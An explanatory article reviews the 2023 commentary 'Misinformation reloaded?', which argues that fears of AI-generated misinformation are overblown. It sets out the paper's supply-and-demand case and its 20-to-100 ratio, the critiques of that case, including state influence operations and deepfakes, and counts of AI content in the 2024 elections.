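# "Misinformation reloaded?": the argument that fears about AI-generated misinformation are overstated

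## What the 2023 paper argued

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video on request. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 made such a system available to anyone with a web browser, and many journalists and researchers soon expected a surge of misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whether or not it is meant to deceive. In October 2023, three researchers based in Europe argued in "Misinformation reloaded?" that this fear was exaggerated. They said that the amount of misinformation people consume depends mainly on demand, whereas generative AI mostly affects the supply.

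The alarm was based partly on testing. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, tried ChatGPT on 100 false narratives from its own catalogue. Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi (2023), in *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader*, reported that the chatbot produced false and misleading claims 80% of the time. In The New York Times' *Disinformation Researchers Raise Alarms About A.I. Chatbots* (2023), NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, called it "the most powerful tool for spreading misinformation" the internet had seen. The same month, Axios' *Chatbots trigger next misinformation nightmare* (2023) quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus warning that matters were "getting worse fast". In July, Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) relayed estimates that AI systems might soon be the source of at least 99% of what is online. NewsGuard had measured what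 a chatbot would write when asked, and the three researchers took up the separate question of whether anybody would read or believe the result.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier published *Misinformation reloaded?* in 2023. Simon, a communication researcher now at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, was then a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute. Altay, an experimental psychologist at the University of Zurich, had earlier held a fellowship at the Reuters Institute. Mercier, at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, studies reasoning and "epistemic vigilance", the ways in which people check what others tell them. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi had already listed six misconceptions about misinformation, including the idea that the internet is rife with it.

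The paper is a commentary that reviews other people's studies and presents no new data. Its publisher, the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, asks for commentaries to be evidence-based essays of no more than 2,000 words and puts submissions through double-blind peer review, according to HKS Misinformation Review's *Submit a Manuscript*. The paper appeared on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the accompanying press release, *Fears about the impact of Generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, Simon (2023) urged that moral panics should not drive the debate over regulation.

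Simon and colleagues sorted the fears they found in articles, news reports and social media into a table of four:

1. Generative AI makes misinformation cheap to produce at scale, so that ill-intentioned people can drown out factual content or sow confusion.
2. It makes misinformation better: more plausible, harder to debunk and therefore more persuasive.
3. It makes misinformation personal, by fitting it to the tastes and beliefs of each user.
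4. It makes mistakes. A chatbot can state something false in a plausible way, and a user with no wish to mislead anyone may believe it and pass it on.

They answer the first three and set the fourth aside because they think such errors vary too much between versions of a tool. They expect chatbots to mislead some people with little experience online, but see no clear way for the mistakes of well-meaning users to become a significant risk to society. They also trust publishers to control how newsrooms use the technology, though they concede that some may fail to. Their conclusion that fears are "overblown" therefore applies far better to misinformation that people make deliberately with AI than to errors that chatbots make on their own.

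### Supply and demand

The reply to the first fear is the core of the paper. It borrows two words from economics: supply, for how much misinformation people produce and make available, and demand, for how much of it people want and seek out. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs like this:

1. Extra supply raises consumption only if supply is scarce or if there is unmet demand, meaning a wish for misinformation that existing content does not satisfy.
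2. Supply is not scarce. Misinformation costs little to make and little to find, it rarely sits behind a paywall, and a great many misleading posts already go unnoticed.
3. There is no large unmet demand. People have always been good at making up stories, and those who want false ones can find them, online or off.
4. Attention is finite, and a falsehood has no effect until somebody sees it. Generative AI does not add hours to the day.
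5. So the extra supply that generative AI makes possible will do little to the spread of misinformation.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the hardest to test directly because nobody has a way to measure unmet demand. Simon and colleagues support it by arguing that pieces of misinformation are interchangeable, since consumers care much more about the broad narrative than the particular story. Someone who wants to hear that vaccines are dangerous can make do with almost any article that says so, and the thousandth serves no purpose that the first dozen did not. The fourth premise is safer but supports less of the argument. Limited attention restricts how much content of every kind people can take in, but it does not determine what share of their attention goes to falsehoods. To account for that share, the argument has to rely on demand.

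Consumption of misinformation can be measured, and for this the paper relies on studies from before the generative AI boom. The broadest, *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020), combined nationally representative American panels for television, desktop and mobile use from January 2016 to December 2018. The television panel alone had about 100,000 members. The study defined "fake news" consumption as time spent on 98 websites that researchers, fact-checkers or journalists had identified as fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan, plus an estimate of brief exposure in social media feeds and search results. The average American spent about 460 minutes a day on all media, of which about 400 were unrelated to news. Television supplied 54 minutes of news and the internet fewer than ten. Fake news accounted for 0.15%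 of total media time, or roughly 40 seconds a day, which was about 1% of the time people spent on news.

Allen and colleagues acknowledged that, because they classified whole websites and programmes, they missed false claims in generally reliable outlets and in social media posts that didn't link to a site. They also said that the prevalence of fake news doesn't establish how much influence it has, since a small amount might have a large effect or be concentrated among a few vulnerable groups. However, their definition of fake news was broad enough to include partisan sites such as Breitbart, and stricter definitions didn't discernibly change the main result.

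An average of 40 seconds can come from a few people seeing a lot, and on Twitter, at least, exposure was concentrated in this way. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched 16,442 active accounts to American voter records and sampled the tweets of everyone those accounts followed, from August to early December 2016. Links to fake news sources made up 5% of the political links that could have reached the panel, but 1% of the panel received 80% of them. Just 0.1% of the panel, some 16 accounts, posted nearly 80% of the fake news links that panel members shared. Many of these heaviest accounts were probably part human and part automated. With the outliers removed, fake news sources supplied on average 1.18% of the political links in a person's feed. If people saw one in twenty of the tweets in their feeds, they encountered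 links to fake news sources about ten times on average in the last month of the campaign.

Grinberg and colleagues also found that people with ten times as much political content in their feeds had double the proportion of fake news in it, and so twenty times as much in absolute terms. This finding bears more directly on demand than the study's headline figures do. They took it as a sign that those most interested in politics select such sources more strongly. That reading is natural, since users choose whom to follow, although feed data cannot fully separate what people looked for from what a few prolific posters put in front of them. Simon and colleagues also cite research in which consumers of misinformation are distinguished by distrust of institutions and strong partisanship rather than by access to misinformation, which everyone has.

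Their last piece of evidence is a comparison of countries. Alper (2023), in *There are higher levels of conspiracy beliefs in more corrupt countries*, ran four studies, each covering 21 to 25 countries and between 4,935 and 24,424 participants. In all four, people in more corrupt countries were more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Cordonier and Cafiero (2024), in *Public sector corruption is fertile ground for conspiracy beliefs*, which Simon and colleagues cited as a preprint, found the same link across 26 countries. The link held after they controlled for democracy, press freedom, unemployment, homicide, inequality and human development. They suggest that corruption makes conspiracies less implausible, because a story about secret collusion sounds reasonable where officials do collude in secret.

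Simon and colleagues infer that because conspiracy theories are available everywhere, yet belief in them varies with local conditions, demand must explain the difference. This is the weakest of the three supports, because the studies correlate corruption with belief, and Simon and colleagues assume that supply is much the same from country to country. Taken together, the evidence makes a good case that supply was not limiting consumption in the late 2010s, since Americans could have had far more misinformation than they took, for free. The further conclusion that nobody was waiting for a kind of falsehood that did not yet exist is more speculative.

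### Better fakes, and the 20-to-100 claim

The second fear is that generative AI will improve the quality of misinformation. It can give a false article a professional tone and scientific-looking references, and it can produce a deepfake, a realistic image, recording or video of something that did not happen. Simon and colleagues accept that such features can make a source more credible, but reply that tools such as Photoshop have long let people make invented pictures look real. Producers of misinformation may also choose to leave their work rough, because polish can make it seem less authentic or harder to follow. Simon and colleagues note that fact-checkers struggle more with cheap fakes, which are misleading media made without AI, for instance by cropping a photograph or giving it a false caption, than with deepfakes. They also say briefly that the "liar's dividend", the advantage a person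 gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, depends more on partisanship and trust than on the technology.

Their second reply again relies on the exposure studies. If most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and rarely see misinformation, they will rarely see higher-quality misinformation either.

The third reply is that generative AI can also help journalists and so make reliable news more appealing. Because reliable content is so much more common, Simon and colleagues write, AI would "tip the scales" towards misinformation only if it added 20 to 100 times as much to the appeal of false content as to that of reliable news. They give no derivation, but cite *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022), which two of the three wrote with the cognitive scientist Alberto Acerbi. The ratio does not appear in that paper's main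 text either, but it is easy to reconstruct from the figures there.

If 5 of every 100 news items a person sees are false, reliable items outnumber false ones 19 to 1, or roughly 20 to 1. If only 1 is false, the ratio is 99 to 1, or roughly 100 to 1. Acerbi and colleagues treat 1% to 5% as a realistic range for the share of misinformation, after surveying earlier estimates that put it at 0.7% to 6% of the online news diet in the United States, 4% to 5% in France, about 1% in Germany and 0.1% in the United Kingdom.

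To get from a ratio of items to a ratio of appeal takes one more step, and the 2022 paper has the tool for it. Acerbi and colleagues score an information environment by the share of news items that are reliable and accepted, minus the share that are false and accepted. Write *m* for the share of items that are false, *r* for the rate at which people accept reliable items and *f* for the rate at which they accept false ones. Then

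score = (1 − *m*) × *r* − *m* × *f*

If AI raises *r*, the score rises by (1 − *m*) times the increase, and if it raises *f*, the score falls by *m* times the increase. The score falls overall only if *f* rises more than (1 − *m*)/*m* times as much as *r*. That ratio is 19 when 5% of items are false and 99 when 1% are.

Suppose AI makes people one percentage point more likely to accept reliable news. If 5 of every 100 items are false, people accept 0.95 more true items than before. To cancel this gain, acceptance of the false items would have to rise by 19 points, say from 30% to 49%. If only 1 item in 100 is false, it would have to rise by 99 points, which is impossible from a start of 30%.

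So the arithmetic holds, but the claim has force only if AI makes reliable news more appealing. If it doesn't, any gain for misinformation makes the score worse, whether the factor is 20 or 100. Simon and colleagues mention that AI may facilitate journalists' work "in some areas" but don't estimate how much more appealing the news would become. The ratio also describes an average news diet. In the data of Allen and colleagues, about 2% of the desktop panel consumed more fake news than mainstream news, though most of them read very little online news of any kind. For that 2%, the factor is below one.

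The more elaborate 2022 simulations gave a similar result. Acerbi and colleagues modelled 1,000 people who saw 5% misinformation and 95% reliable news. These people accepted 60% of reliable items and 30% of false ones, rates taken from experiments. Reducing acceptance of misinformation to zero improved the score about as much as raising acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 61%. The formula gives a slightly larger rise, about 1.6 points. The difference probably arises because the model varies individuals around the average, so some still accept a little misinformation when the average is set to zero. When people began by accepting 90% of misinformation, reducing this to zero improved the score only about as much as a four-point rise in acceptance of reliable news.

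Two extensions of the model let misinformation do indirect damage. In one, each falsehood a person accepts makes them more likely to reject reliable news, and each true item they accept makes them less likely to. Even when the effect of falsehoods was a hundred times stronger, the simulated people were still more likely to accept reliable news than misinformation. In the other, accepting an item makes items of its kind more common, as sharing and recommendation algorithms might. Misinformation took over only when this feedback was a hundred times stronger for false items than for true ones. Both hundredfold figures measure the strength of feedback loops and are separate from the 20-to-100 claim, which is about appeal.

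The model of Acerbi and colleagues assumes that one false item does as much harm as one true item does good. They concede that it leaves out the possibility of a few extraordinarily damaging falsehoods. They answer that a true item of equal value could counter each such falsehood, and that even alarming misinformation seems mostly to have had minimal effects. The first point holds only when the correction reaches the people who saw the falsehood.

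### Personalised misinformation

The third fear is about combining generative AI with microtargeting, the practice of sending different messages to narrow groups or individuals based on data about them. A language model could in principle write a separate falsehood for every voter. Simon and colleagues answer that the difficult part is getting a message to the right person, and that generative AI does not improve the advertising and data systems that do this. They argue that the cost of reaching people, rather than the cost of creating content, "remains a bottleneck". They add that the language models of 2023 had no direct information about individual users, that many people pay no attention to political messages, and that the persuasive effects of microtargeting, including in early trials with language models, had been limited and dependent on context. These arguments reflect a general view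 that Mercier had defended in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), that persuasion is difficult and people are less gullible than others suppose. In a footnote, they mention chatbots that might befriend people at scale and then mislead them, but set the idea aside as speculative.

### The limits the authors admit

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that they rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with rich and competitive media. They cannot rule out that generative AI does more harm in other countries, though they add that it might also do more good there. Other research shares this gap. *Towards the study of world misinformation* (2025), another commentary in the same journal, criticized research for still leaning heavily on online studies from a few wealthy nations. The 20-to-100 figure is especially vulnerable to this problem because it depends entirely on how rare misinformation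 is. In a country where a fifth of the news that people see is false, the same formula gives a factor of 4.

Simon and colleagues still see a role for governments and newsrooms. They write that if misinformation is rare in rich democracies, that is thanks to journalists, fact-checkers and other experts, and to norms these professions built up over time. On this account, exposure could rise if that work or those norms weakened. They want these institutions strengthened, and they expect journalists and human rights advocates to need new practices for AI, such as rules on disclosure and ways to trace where content came from. They call efforts at regulation "laudable and required" and ask that they rest on the best available evidence. They also argue that speculative warnings can lower trust in accurate news and draw attention away from harms that do not depend on mass persuasion, such as nonconsensual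 pornography, identity theft and scams.

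## The case against the paper

The 2023 argument depends on demand for misinformation being limited, so most objections try to show that extra supply can do damage anyway. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) disputes the paper by name, challenging its account of what holds deepfakes back. Most of the other work discussed here bears on the paper's conclusion but was not written as a reply to it. Most of the replies to these objections come from *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a much longer defence that two of the paper's three authors published through the Knight First Amendment Institute in July 2025.

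### Supply and what people see

The demand argument works best for people who choose what they read. Suppose that 100 news items exist, 5 of them false, and that AI adds 5 more false ones. A reader who opens only sites she already trusts never sees the new items, so her exposure doesn't change. But for a reader whose feed draws at random from all the items, the false share rises from 5% to about 9.5% (10 of 105), even though her demand for misinformation hasn't changed.

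This also weakens the 20-to-100 claim, which assumes that the share of false items is fixed. If AI doubles the number of false items, reliable items in the random feed outnumber false ones by 9.5 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. Suppose the reader accepts 60% of reliable items and 30% of false ones, the rates that Acerbi, Altay and Mercier used in 2022. Their score for her information then falls from 55.5 points to 51.4, and about two-thirds of that loss comes from true items that she no longer sees. The whole loss disappears if AI also doubles the supply of reliable news, because 10 false items in 200 is still 5%.

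Recommendation software favours what users watch and share, which is a kind of demand, so no real feed draws at random. Simon and Altay add that most people rely on a few trusted sources for news and politics, and that the people most susceptible to misinformation go looking for it. Most news consumption is therefore probably closer to the first reader's than the second's. It is hard to say how much closer for services that fill a feed with videos from strangers, because the two main exposure studies behind the 2023 paper used American data from no later than 2018.

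The objection is stronger where few messages compete for attention, as in a "data void", a subject on which little circulates, or in the first hours of breaking news. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* warns of last-minute fakes that deter people from voting or show a candidate at an event that never happened. In Taiwan, a mistranslated government alert described a satellite passing overhead as a missile, and Daepp and colleagues describe flurries of AI-written posts that followed. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared such surges to a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers overwhelm a website with traffic.

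Simon and Altay concede that AI content could have more impact in these conditions, but see no reason why it would outperform authentic content or other falsehoods. Their point about authentic content is weak, because a data void contains little of it, but their point about other falsehoods is better, since a rumour typed by hand can fill the same gap.

The Taiwanese posts were examples of "AIPasta", in which AI rewords one message many times so that the copies look independent. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* links the tactic to the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a claim more believable after seeing it repeatedly. Daepp and colleagues also cite experiments in which AIPasta was more likely than word-for-word copies to be mistaken for a real consensus. If so, similar falsehoods are not quite as interchangeable as the 2023 paper assumed, because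 another post can make a claim look more widely held even though it may tell the reader nothing new. A reader still has to see many of the posts, however, so the limit on attention applies here too.

### Cheaper production and borrowed credibility

McKay, Tenove and colleagues, in *Harmful Hallucinations*, object that generative AI lowers the cost of tactics that already plague social media. "Misinformation reloaded?" answers that the cost was already close to nothing. This answer can be tested against a Russian operation that switched to AI partway through.

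In *Generative propaganda* (not the similarly titled study by Daepp and colleagues), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) examined DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and used the names of fictional journalists. Until 20 September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. From then on, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The change is easy to date because the operators sometimes left the model's notes in the published text, including one about an article's cynical tone towards the US government and NATO.

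The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. They measured this increase against the site's busier months, because activity had slumped in the two months before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated the gain. The operators could also draw on a wider range of sources, because they could use AI to slant mainstream articles, whereas before they had needed to find articles that were already slanted.

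The extra volume did not noticeably reduce quality. Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten the site published before the switch and ten it published after. Reading articles from either period made people more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but not significantly so, and readers found the website about equally credible in either case.

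The result shows that cost had been limiting even an operation that could copy its articles for free. Wack and colleagues measured what the site published, not how many people saw it, so the study doesn't show that anyone read more propaganda. They also can't rule out that something else changed inside the operation at the same time. Simon, Altay and Mercier could accept all the study's figures without changing their conclusion.

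The extra articles may have been useful even if nobody read them, though. Wack and colleagues think they served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper, while it published more than a dozen invented stories among them, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One of these stories claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. "Misinformation reloaded?" treats false articles as competitors for attention and overlooks those meant to make another article believable. Nobody knows whether the yacht story would have spread less on a site with fewer articles.

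On 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation that borrowed its credibility from real outlets, and named it "Bogus Bylines". According to Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026), the operators used seven fictitious authors to place almost 100 articles in online publications around the world. One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", had an opinion column in a small Florida newspaper warning Americans about the consequences of war with Iran, and similar pieces under his name ran in Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. The operators used ChatGPT to revise the articles and write cover letters to editors, and pitched the articles to small and medium-sized outlets (Iran Journal, *Erfundene Journalisten*, 2026). The false bylines deceived readers about who was addressing them, which an opinion column can do without stating anything false about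 the war.

A reader who trusts her local paper has some reason to trust its columnists, and the Iranian operators used AI to gain that trust. This counts against Simon and Altay's reply that AI could "hardly be used to increase the perceived trustworthiness of the source". Better-known outlets have made similar mistakes. *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026) exposed an expert who did not exist. Some people buy a reputation instead. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes brothers who bought legitimate news sites and filled them with AI content. They say they get 50 million page views a month, though much of what they publish may be junk rather than misinformation.

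Simon and Altay partly answer this. They argue that a news source caught using AI to mislead its audience would rarely survive, so trusted outlets have every reason to avoid doing so. That covers outlets that set out to deceive, but in the Iranian case the operators deceived the outlets too. Editors who care about reputation have a motive to check who a contributor is, but a small newsroom may not have the time. Still, a hundred columns scattered over minor publications are a tiny part of the world's news. The case weakens the claim that AI cannot manufacture a trustworthy source much more than the claim that most people see little misinformation.

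Simon and Altay have shifted their own position on who gains from AI. In 2023, they and Mercier knew of no argument that AI would massively favour misinformation over reliable news. In 2025, Simon and Altay offered the start of one. News organisations hold back from AI because errors would damage their reputations, whereas people who fabricate content have little to lose. Newsrooms also have more money, so savings matter less to them. Simon and Altay therefore assume that making high-quality content cheaper and faster to produce benefits misinformation producers proportionally more than newsrooms.

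A benefit can be proportionally greater without being 20 times greater, let alone 100. But that ratio assumes that AI helps reliable news too, and they now expect newsrooms to be cautious. They deny that the change matters much, arguing that people accept falsehoods far more because of the narrative and the source than because of how polished they look. In a footnote, they allow that polished fakes may replace some crude ones now that a convincing deepfake takes minutes to make, and they call the effect on persuasion an open question. Their case now relies more on demand for misinformation than it did in 2023.

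### Rare exposure and serious harm

Low average exposure is a poor measure of harm if the harm depends on who sees a falsehood and when. Ten thousand views of a false rumour might start a riot if they are all in one town, even if the same number spread across a country would do nothing. Indian fact-checkers and journalists told Daepp and colleagues they feared that AI content could deepen communal divisions and set off violence between religious groups or castes. It also matters who repeats the falsehood. A member of Congress who repeats a false story about Ukraine during a debate on aid to the country has more influence than another anonymous account.

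Simon and Altay respond by quoting a 2024 review by Budak and colleagues, which found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low and "concentrated among a narrow fringe" with strong motives to seek it out. They add that people with unfavourable views of vaccines are much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites, and that some people share false stories out of social frustration or because the stories would be interesting if true.

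Critics can also use the finding that a narrow fringe takes in most of the misinformation. That fringe may be where the violence and harassment come from, which a national average would not show, and people who seek out falsehoods may still be influenced by them. But the critics also need to show that AI makes things worse, and the fringe is the group least likely to be short of material. "Misinformation reloaded?" is more convincing than its critics about the routine supply of partisan stories. It is less convincing about single events, because nothing already online can substitute for a fake video of a particular attack in a particular town, released that evening.

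### What holds deepfakes back

Daepp and colleagues accept that deceptive political deepfakes were rarer in 2024 than researchers had expected, but they explain this differently from "Misinformation reloaded?". They interviewed 72 people for a total of 64 hours in Taiwan and India, which both held national elections that year. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, officials and others who defend against propaganda. In India they also spoke to influencers, consultants and advertisers who make political content.

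The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter. They put the prime minister's face on a dancing rapper, dubbed candidates' speeches into other languages with the candidates' approval, and swapped opposition leaders into a Bollywood scene to mock them. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said he had deliberately made one image look cartoonish, because people who follow the narrative "do not care whether the image is real". Simon, Altay and Mercier had made a similar point about quality.

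The disagreement is about why creators held back from deception. Creators told Daepp and colleagues that they feared prosecution and the loss of their reputations. The owner of a successful Instagram page said he would get no more work if others in his small industry caught him doing something shady. Taiwan had made sharing deepfakes of candidates a crime punishable by prison. Fakes also had to fit what people already found plausible, so their makers mostly kept them for moments when facts were in dispute, such as a border skirmish or the media blackout before a vote. Indian fact-checkers noticed that use of the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs fell after it began charging a dollar a month. That fee would hardly deter a political campaign, but paying it tied users to an identifiable account.

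Daepp and colleagues point out that sexual deepfakes and scam advertisements did proliferate, using the same technology and platforms. If quality, cost or distribution had been the main obstacle to political fakes, it should have slowed these as well. Scammers, however, are already breaking the law and have no public reputation to protect. Political campaigns could also overcome the difficulty of reaching an audience by hiring influencers, paying content farms for posts or messaging voters directly on encrypted apps.

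This criticism is only partly fair to the 2023 paper. Daepp and colleagues group it with other work that attributes the scarcity of deepfakes to technical limits, but Simon, Altay and Mercier thought misinformation was already cheap and easy to make. They did call the cost of reaching people a bottleneck, and the trade in paid distribution is evidence against this, although buying reach still costs money. Otherwise, both accounts can be true. Fear of prosecution may explain why few people make deceptive fakes, while limited demand explains why a few more would have little effect.

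Demand limits everyone who spreads misinformation, but laws and reputations restrain only people who can be identified and punished. Daepp and colleagues argue that foreign governments, troll groups and content farms are largely free of these legal and reputational limits, and that AI helps them most by letting them write fluently in other languages, turn text into video and vary their posts enough to escape detection. The Iranian operators fit this description, since they typed their requests in Persian and published in English. So does a network, likely from China, that used ChatGPT for posts against American data centres, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

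Governments may also escape these limits when they use propaganda at home. *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley, 2026) compares six weakened democracies, from Bolivia to Turkey, and finds that political elites are using AI for propaganda to differing degrees. Where those elites control the courts, the threat of prosecution may not restrain them much.

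Daepp and colleagues interviewed mostly experts and elites, spoke to creators only in India, and did not measure whether audiences changed their minds. Creators also have reasons to tell a researcher that they avoid deception. The comparison with scams and sexual deepfakes is stronger evidence than the interviews because it doesn't depend on people's accounts of their own motives.

### Doubt about genuine evidence

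Fakes can also do harm by making people doubt what is real. During the 2024 US campaign, a claim went viral that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris had to be fake because the side of her plane didn't reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024) explained that thousands of people had seen the crowd, journalists had taken their own pictures, and the plane stood at an angle. The incident differs a little from the usual liar's dividend because the claim was used to attack a rival, not to protect someone from evidence of their own misconduct.

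Research on the liar's dividend, the benefit politicians can gain from calling true stories fake, is thin. Simon and Altay cite limited evidence for it from Schiff and colleagues, but doubt that AI adds much to older ways of lying. *Misinformation reloaded?* gives the example of Donald Trump, who questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before the generative AI boom. The paper's emphasis on partisanship and trust is more convincing as an explanation of who believes a denial than as evidence that technology is irrelevant. Supporters may accept any excuse, but people with no strong loyalty could find "it's AI" more plausible as fakes improve. Simon and Altay grant that realistic AI "adds a weapon" to politicians' arsenal.

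On trust more generally, Simon and Altay discuss a small German experiment by Weikmann and colleagues. Participants who saw a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after learning that the video was fake. They also lost confidence in their ability to tell real media from fake, and so did participants who had seen only authentic content. This complicates the idea that deepfakes themselves do the damage, because the second group never saw one. Thinking about fakes may be enough to lower people's confidence. Simon and Altay stress that participants watched a single short deepfake under controlled conditions and that nobody checked whether the doubts lasted.

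"Misinformation reloaded?" predicts that people who grow sceptical will rely more on sources they already trust. That would help the BBC, whose staff can verify a shaky phone video before showing it. It would do less for the person who filmed the video, who has no institution to vouch for them. Journalists interviewed by Daepp and colleagues wanted ways to verify a recording's origin quickly during emerging events, when falsely denying its authenticity would be most useful.

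### Whether 2023 was too early

"Misinformation reloaded?" called the fears overblown less than a year after ChatGPT's release, relying mostly on evidence from before the release. Simon and Altay acknowledge that research lags behind new technology, but they reply that decades of work on campaigns, advertising and earlier media are enough to form reasonable expectations. For instance, they cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

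That is good evidence about leaflets, canvassing and advertisements, which deepfakes and AI-written articles resemble closely enough for the comparison to be useful. It is less informative about uses of AI with no close precedent. The list of fears has also changed since 2023. Relationships between people and chatbots were a footnote in the earlier paper, but in 2025 they were one of six main concerns, alongside the use of chatbots as a source of news.

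The reply about trusted sources could also become outdated fastest for chatbots. Simon and Altay cite a February 2024 survey that found only 12% of Americans had at least some trust in information from ChatGPT about that year's presidential election, and more than a third had never heard of it. If people come to trust a chatbot as they trust a newspaper, relying on trusted sources will no longer protect them from its mistakes.

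## What the 2024 elections and the 2026 US midterms showed

Nearly half the world's population could vote in elections in 2023 and 2024, and many experts expected AI to cause trouble. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and said that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". In April, as Simon and Altay recall, Aspen Digital published a warning that anybody who wasn't worried wasn't paying attention. Sixteen American states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

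### Counting the fakes of 2024

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compared such warnings with what happened. They had a stake in the result because they had predicted that AI would not bring a misinformation apocalypse. They went through all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI to create political content during the 2024 elections worldwide, and judged whether the people behind each one meant to deceive.

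In 39 of the 78 they found no deceptive intent. Some of these were parodies or openly translated speeches. In another, a Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his own voice to read out. They estimated that making something similar to each of the other 39 without AI, for example by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

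Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the cases by intent, not accuracy, so the non-deceptive half includes chatbots' wrong answers to voters, which are misinformation even though nobody meant to mislead. The cost estimates are for single items. At $300 each, a thousand fakes made by hand would cost $300,000, while a thousand made with AI might cost almost nothing. So the estimates show that AI was not essential to the fakes people found in 2024, but they don't show that it makes no difference to someone producing fakes in bulk. To argue that it makes no difference there, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the same point about limited attention as "Misinformation reloaded?".

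A list of fakes also doesn't show what else was circulating. Simon and Altay gathered counts from several countries, and most of these counts compare AI content with a total. The counts came from the researchers Garimella and Chauchard in India, Rahman and colleagues in Bangladesh, the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, the News Literacy Project in the United States, the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

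| Who counted | What they counted | AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Garimella and Chauchard | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India, from a collection of 2 million | Fewer than two dozen, about 1% |
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral AI fakes in the UK general election | 16 cases, no total given |
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral AI fakes in the EU and French elections | 11 cases, no total given |
| News Literacy Project | Examples of misinformation about the 2024 US election | About 6% |
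| Meta | Misinformation that fact-checkers reviewed on its platforms during the elections | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Content that fact-checkers reviewed in Bangladesh | 1.9% |

The Indian figure comes closest to what people saw, because Garimella and Chauchard started from widely shared messages rather than ones reported as false. However, it is a share of all viral messages, including true ones. If one in ten of those messages was false, and the false ones included all the AI content, AI would account for about a tenth of the viral misinformation.

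The fact-checking figures depend on what fact-checkers notice and choose to examine, and they count every item equally, however many people saw it. Suppose fact-checkers review 100 falsehoods, one of them made with AI. If a million people saw that one and 10,000 people saw each of the others, AI accounts for 1% of the fact-checks but about half of the views. The figures could also overstate AI's reach, if few people saw the AI items.

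None of these counts include fakes that fooled everyone. AI fakes may well be harder to catch than other falsehoods, but they would have to be much harder to catch to overturn the result. If Logically Facts had been ten times as likely to catch an ordinary falsehood as an AI one, its 1.35% would correspond to a true share of about 12%. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the WIRED database may have many gaps, and mention a German Marshall Fund list with 133 entries, though that list started in September 2023. The counts are good evidence that most election misinformation in 2024 was made without AI. In the News Literacy Project's data, cheap fakes outnumbered AI-generated content by seven to one.

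### The Biden robocall and the Slovak recording

Two fakes received far more attention than the rest. In one, voters got automated phone calls before the New Hampshire presidential primary in January 2024. A clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that American rules against such calls are years old and apply with or without AI. The Federal Communications Commission, which enforces them, fined the person responsible $6 million. Since the calls played a fixed recording, a hired impersonator could have made it about as easily.

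They also doubt that the call worked, because a listener would have to believe that the president was phoning in person to tell them to stay at home. But a listener needed only to think it was a recorded message, which campaigns send all the time. Still, nobody has shown that the call kept a significant number of people from voting. The case fits the demand argument less well than it fits the claim that AI was unnecessary, because the people who picked up the phone hadn't gone looking for a falsehood. The fine is an example of the deterrent that Daepp and colleagues described.

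People usually cite Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023 as proof that a deepfake can decide an election. Two days before the vote, a fake audio recording went viral in which the pro-European candidate appeared to be involved in electoral fraud. He lost to the pro-Russian candidate, Robert Fico.

Simon and Altay say the recording's effect is unclear. They argue that divisions in Slovak society, distrust of institutions and pro-Russian sentiment probably explain both why so many people shared the recording and why Fico won. If so, Fico's win after the recording spread is not evidence that the recording caused it. They quote Nadal and Jančárik, who find it "reductive" to call this the first election swung by deepfakes, because that ignores how many Slovaks wanted what Fico was offering.

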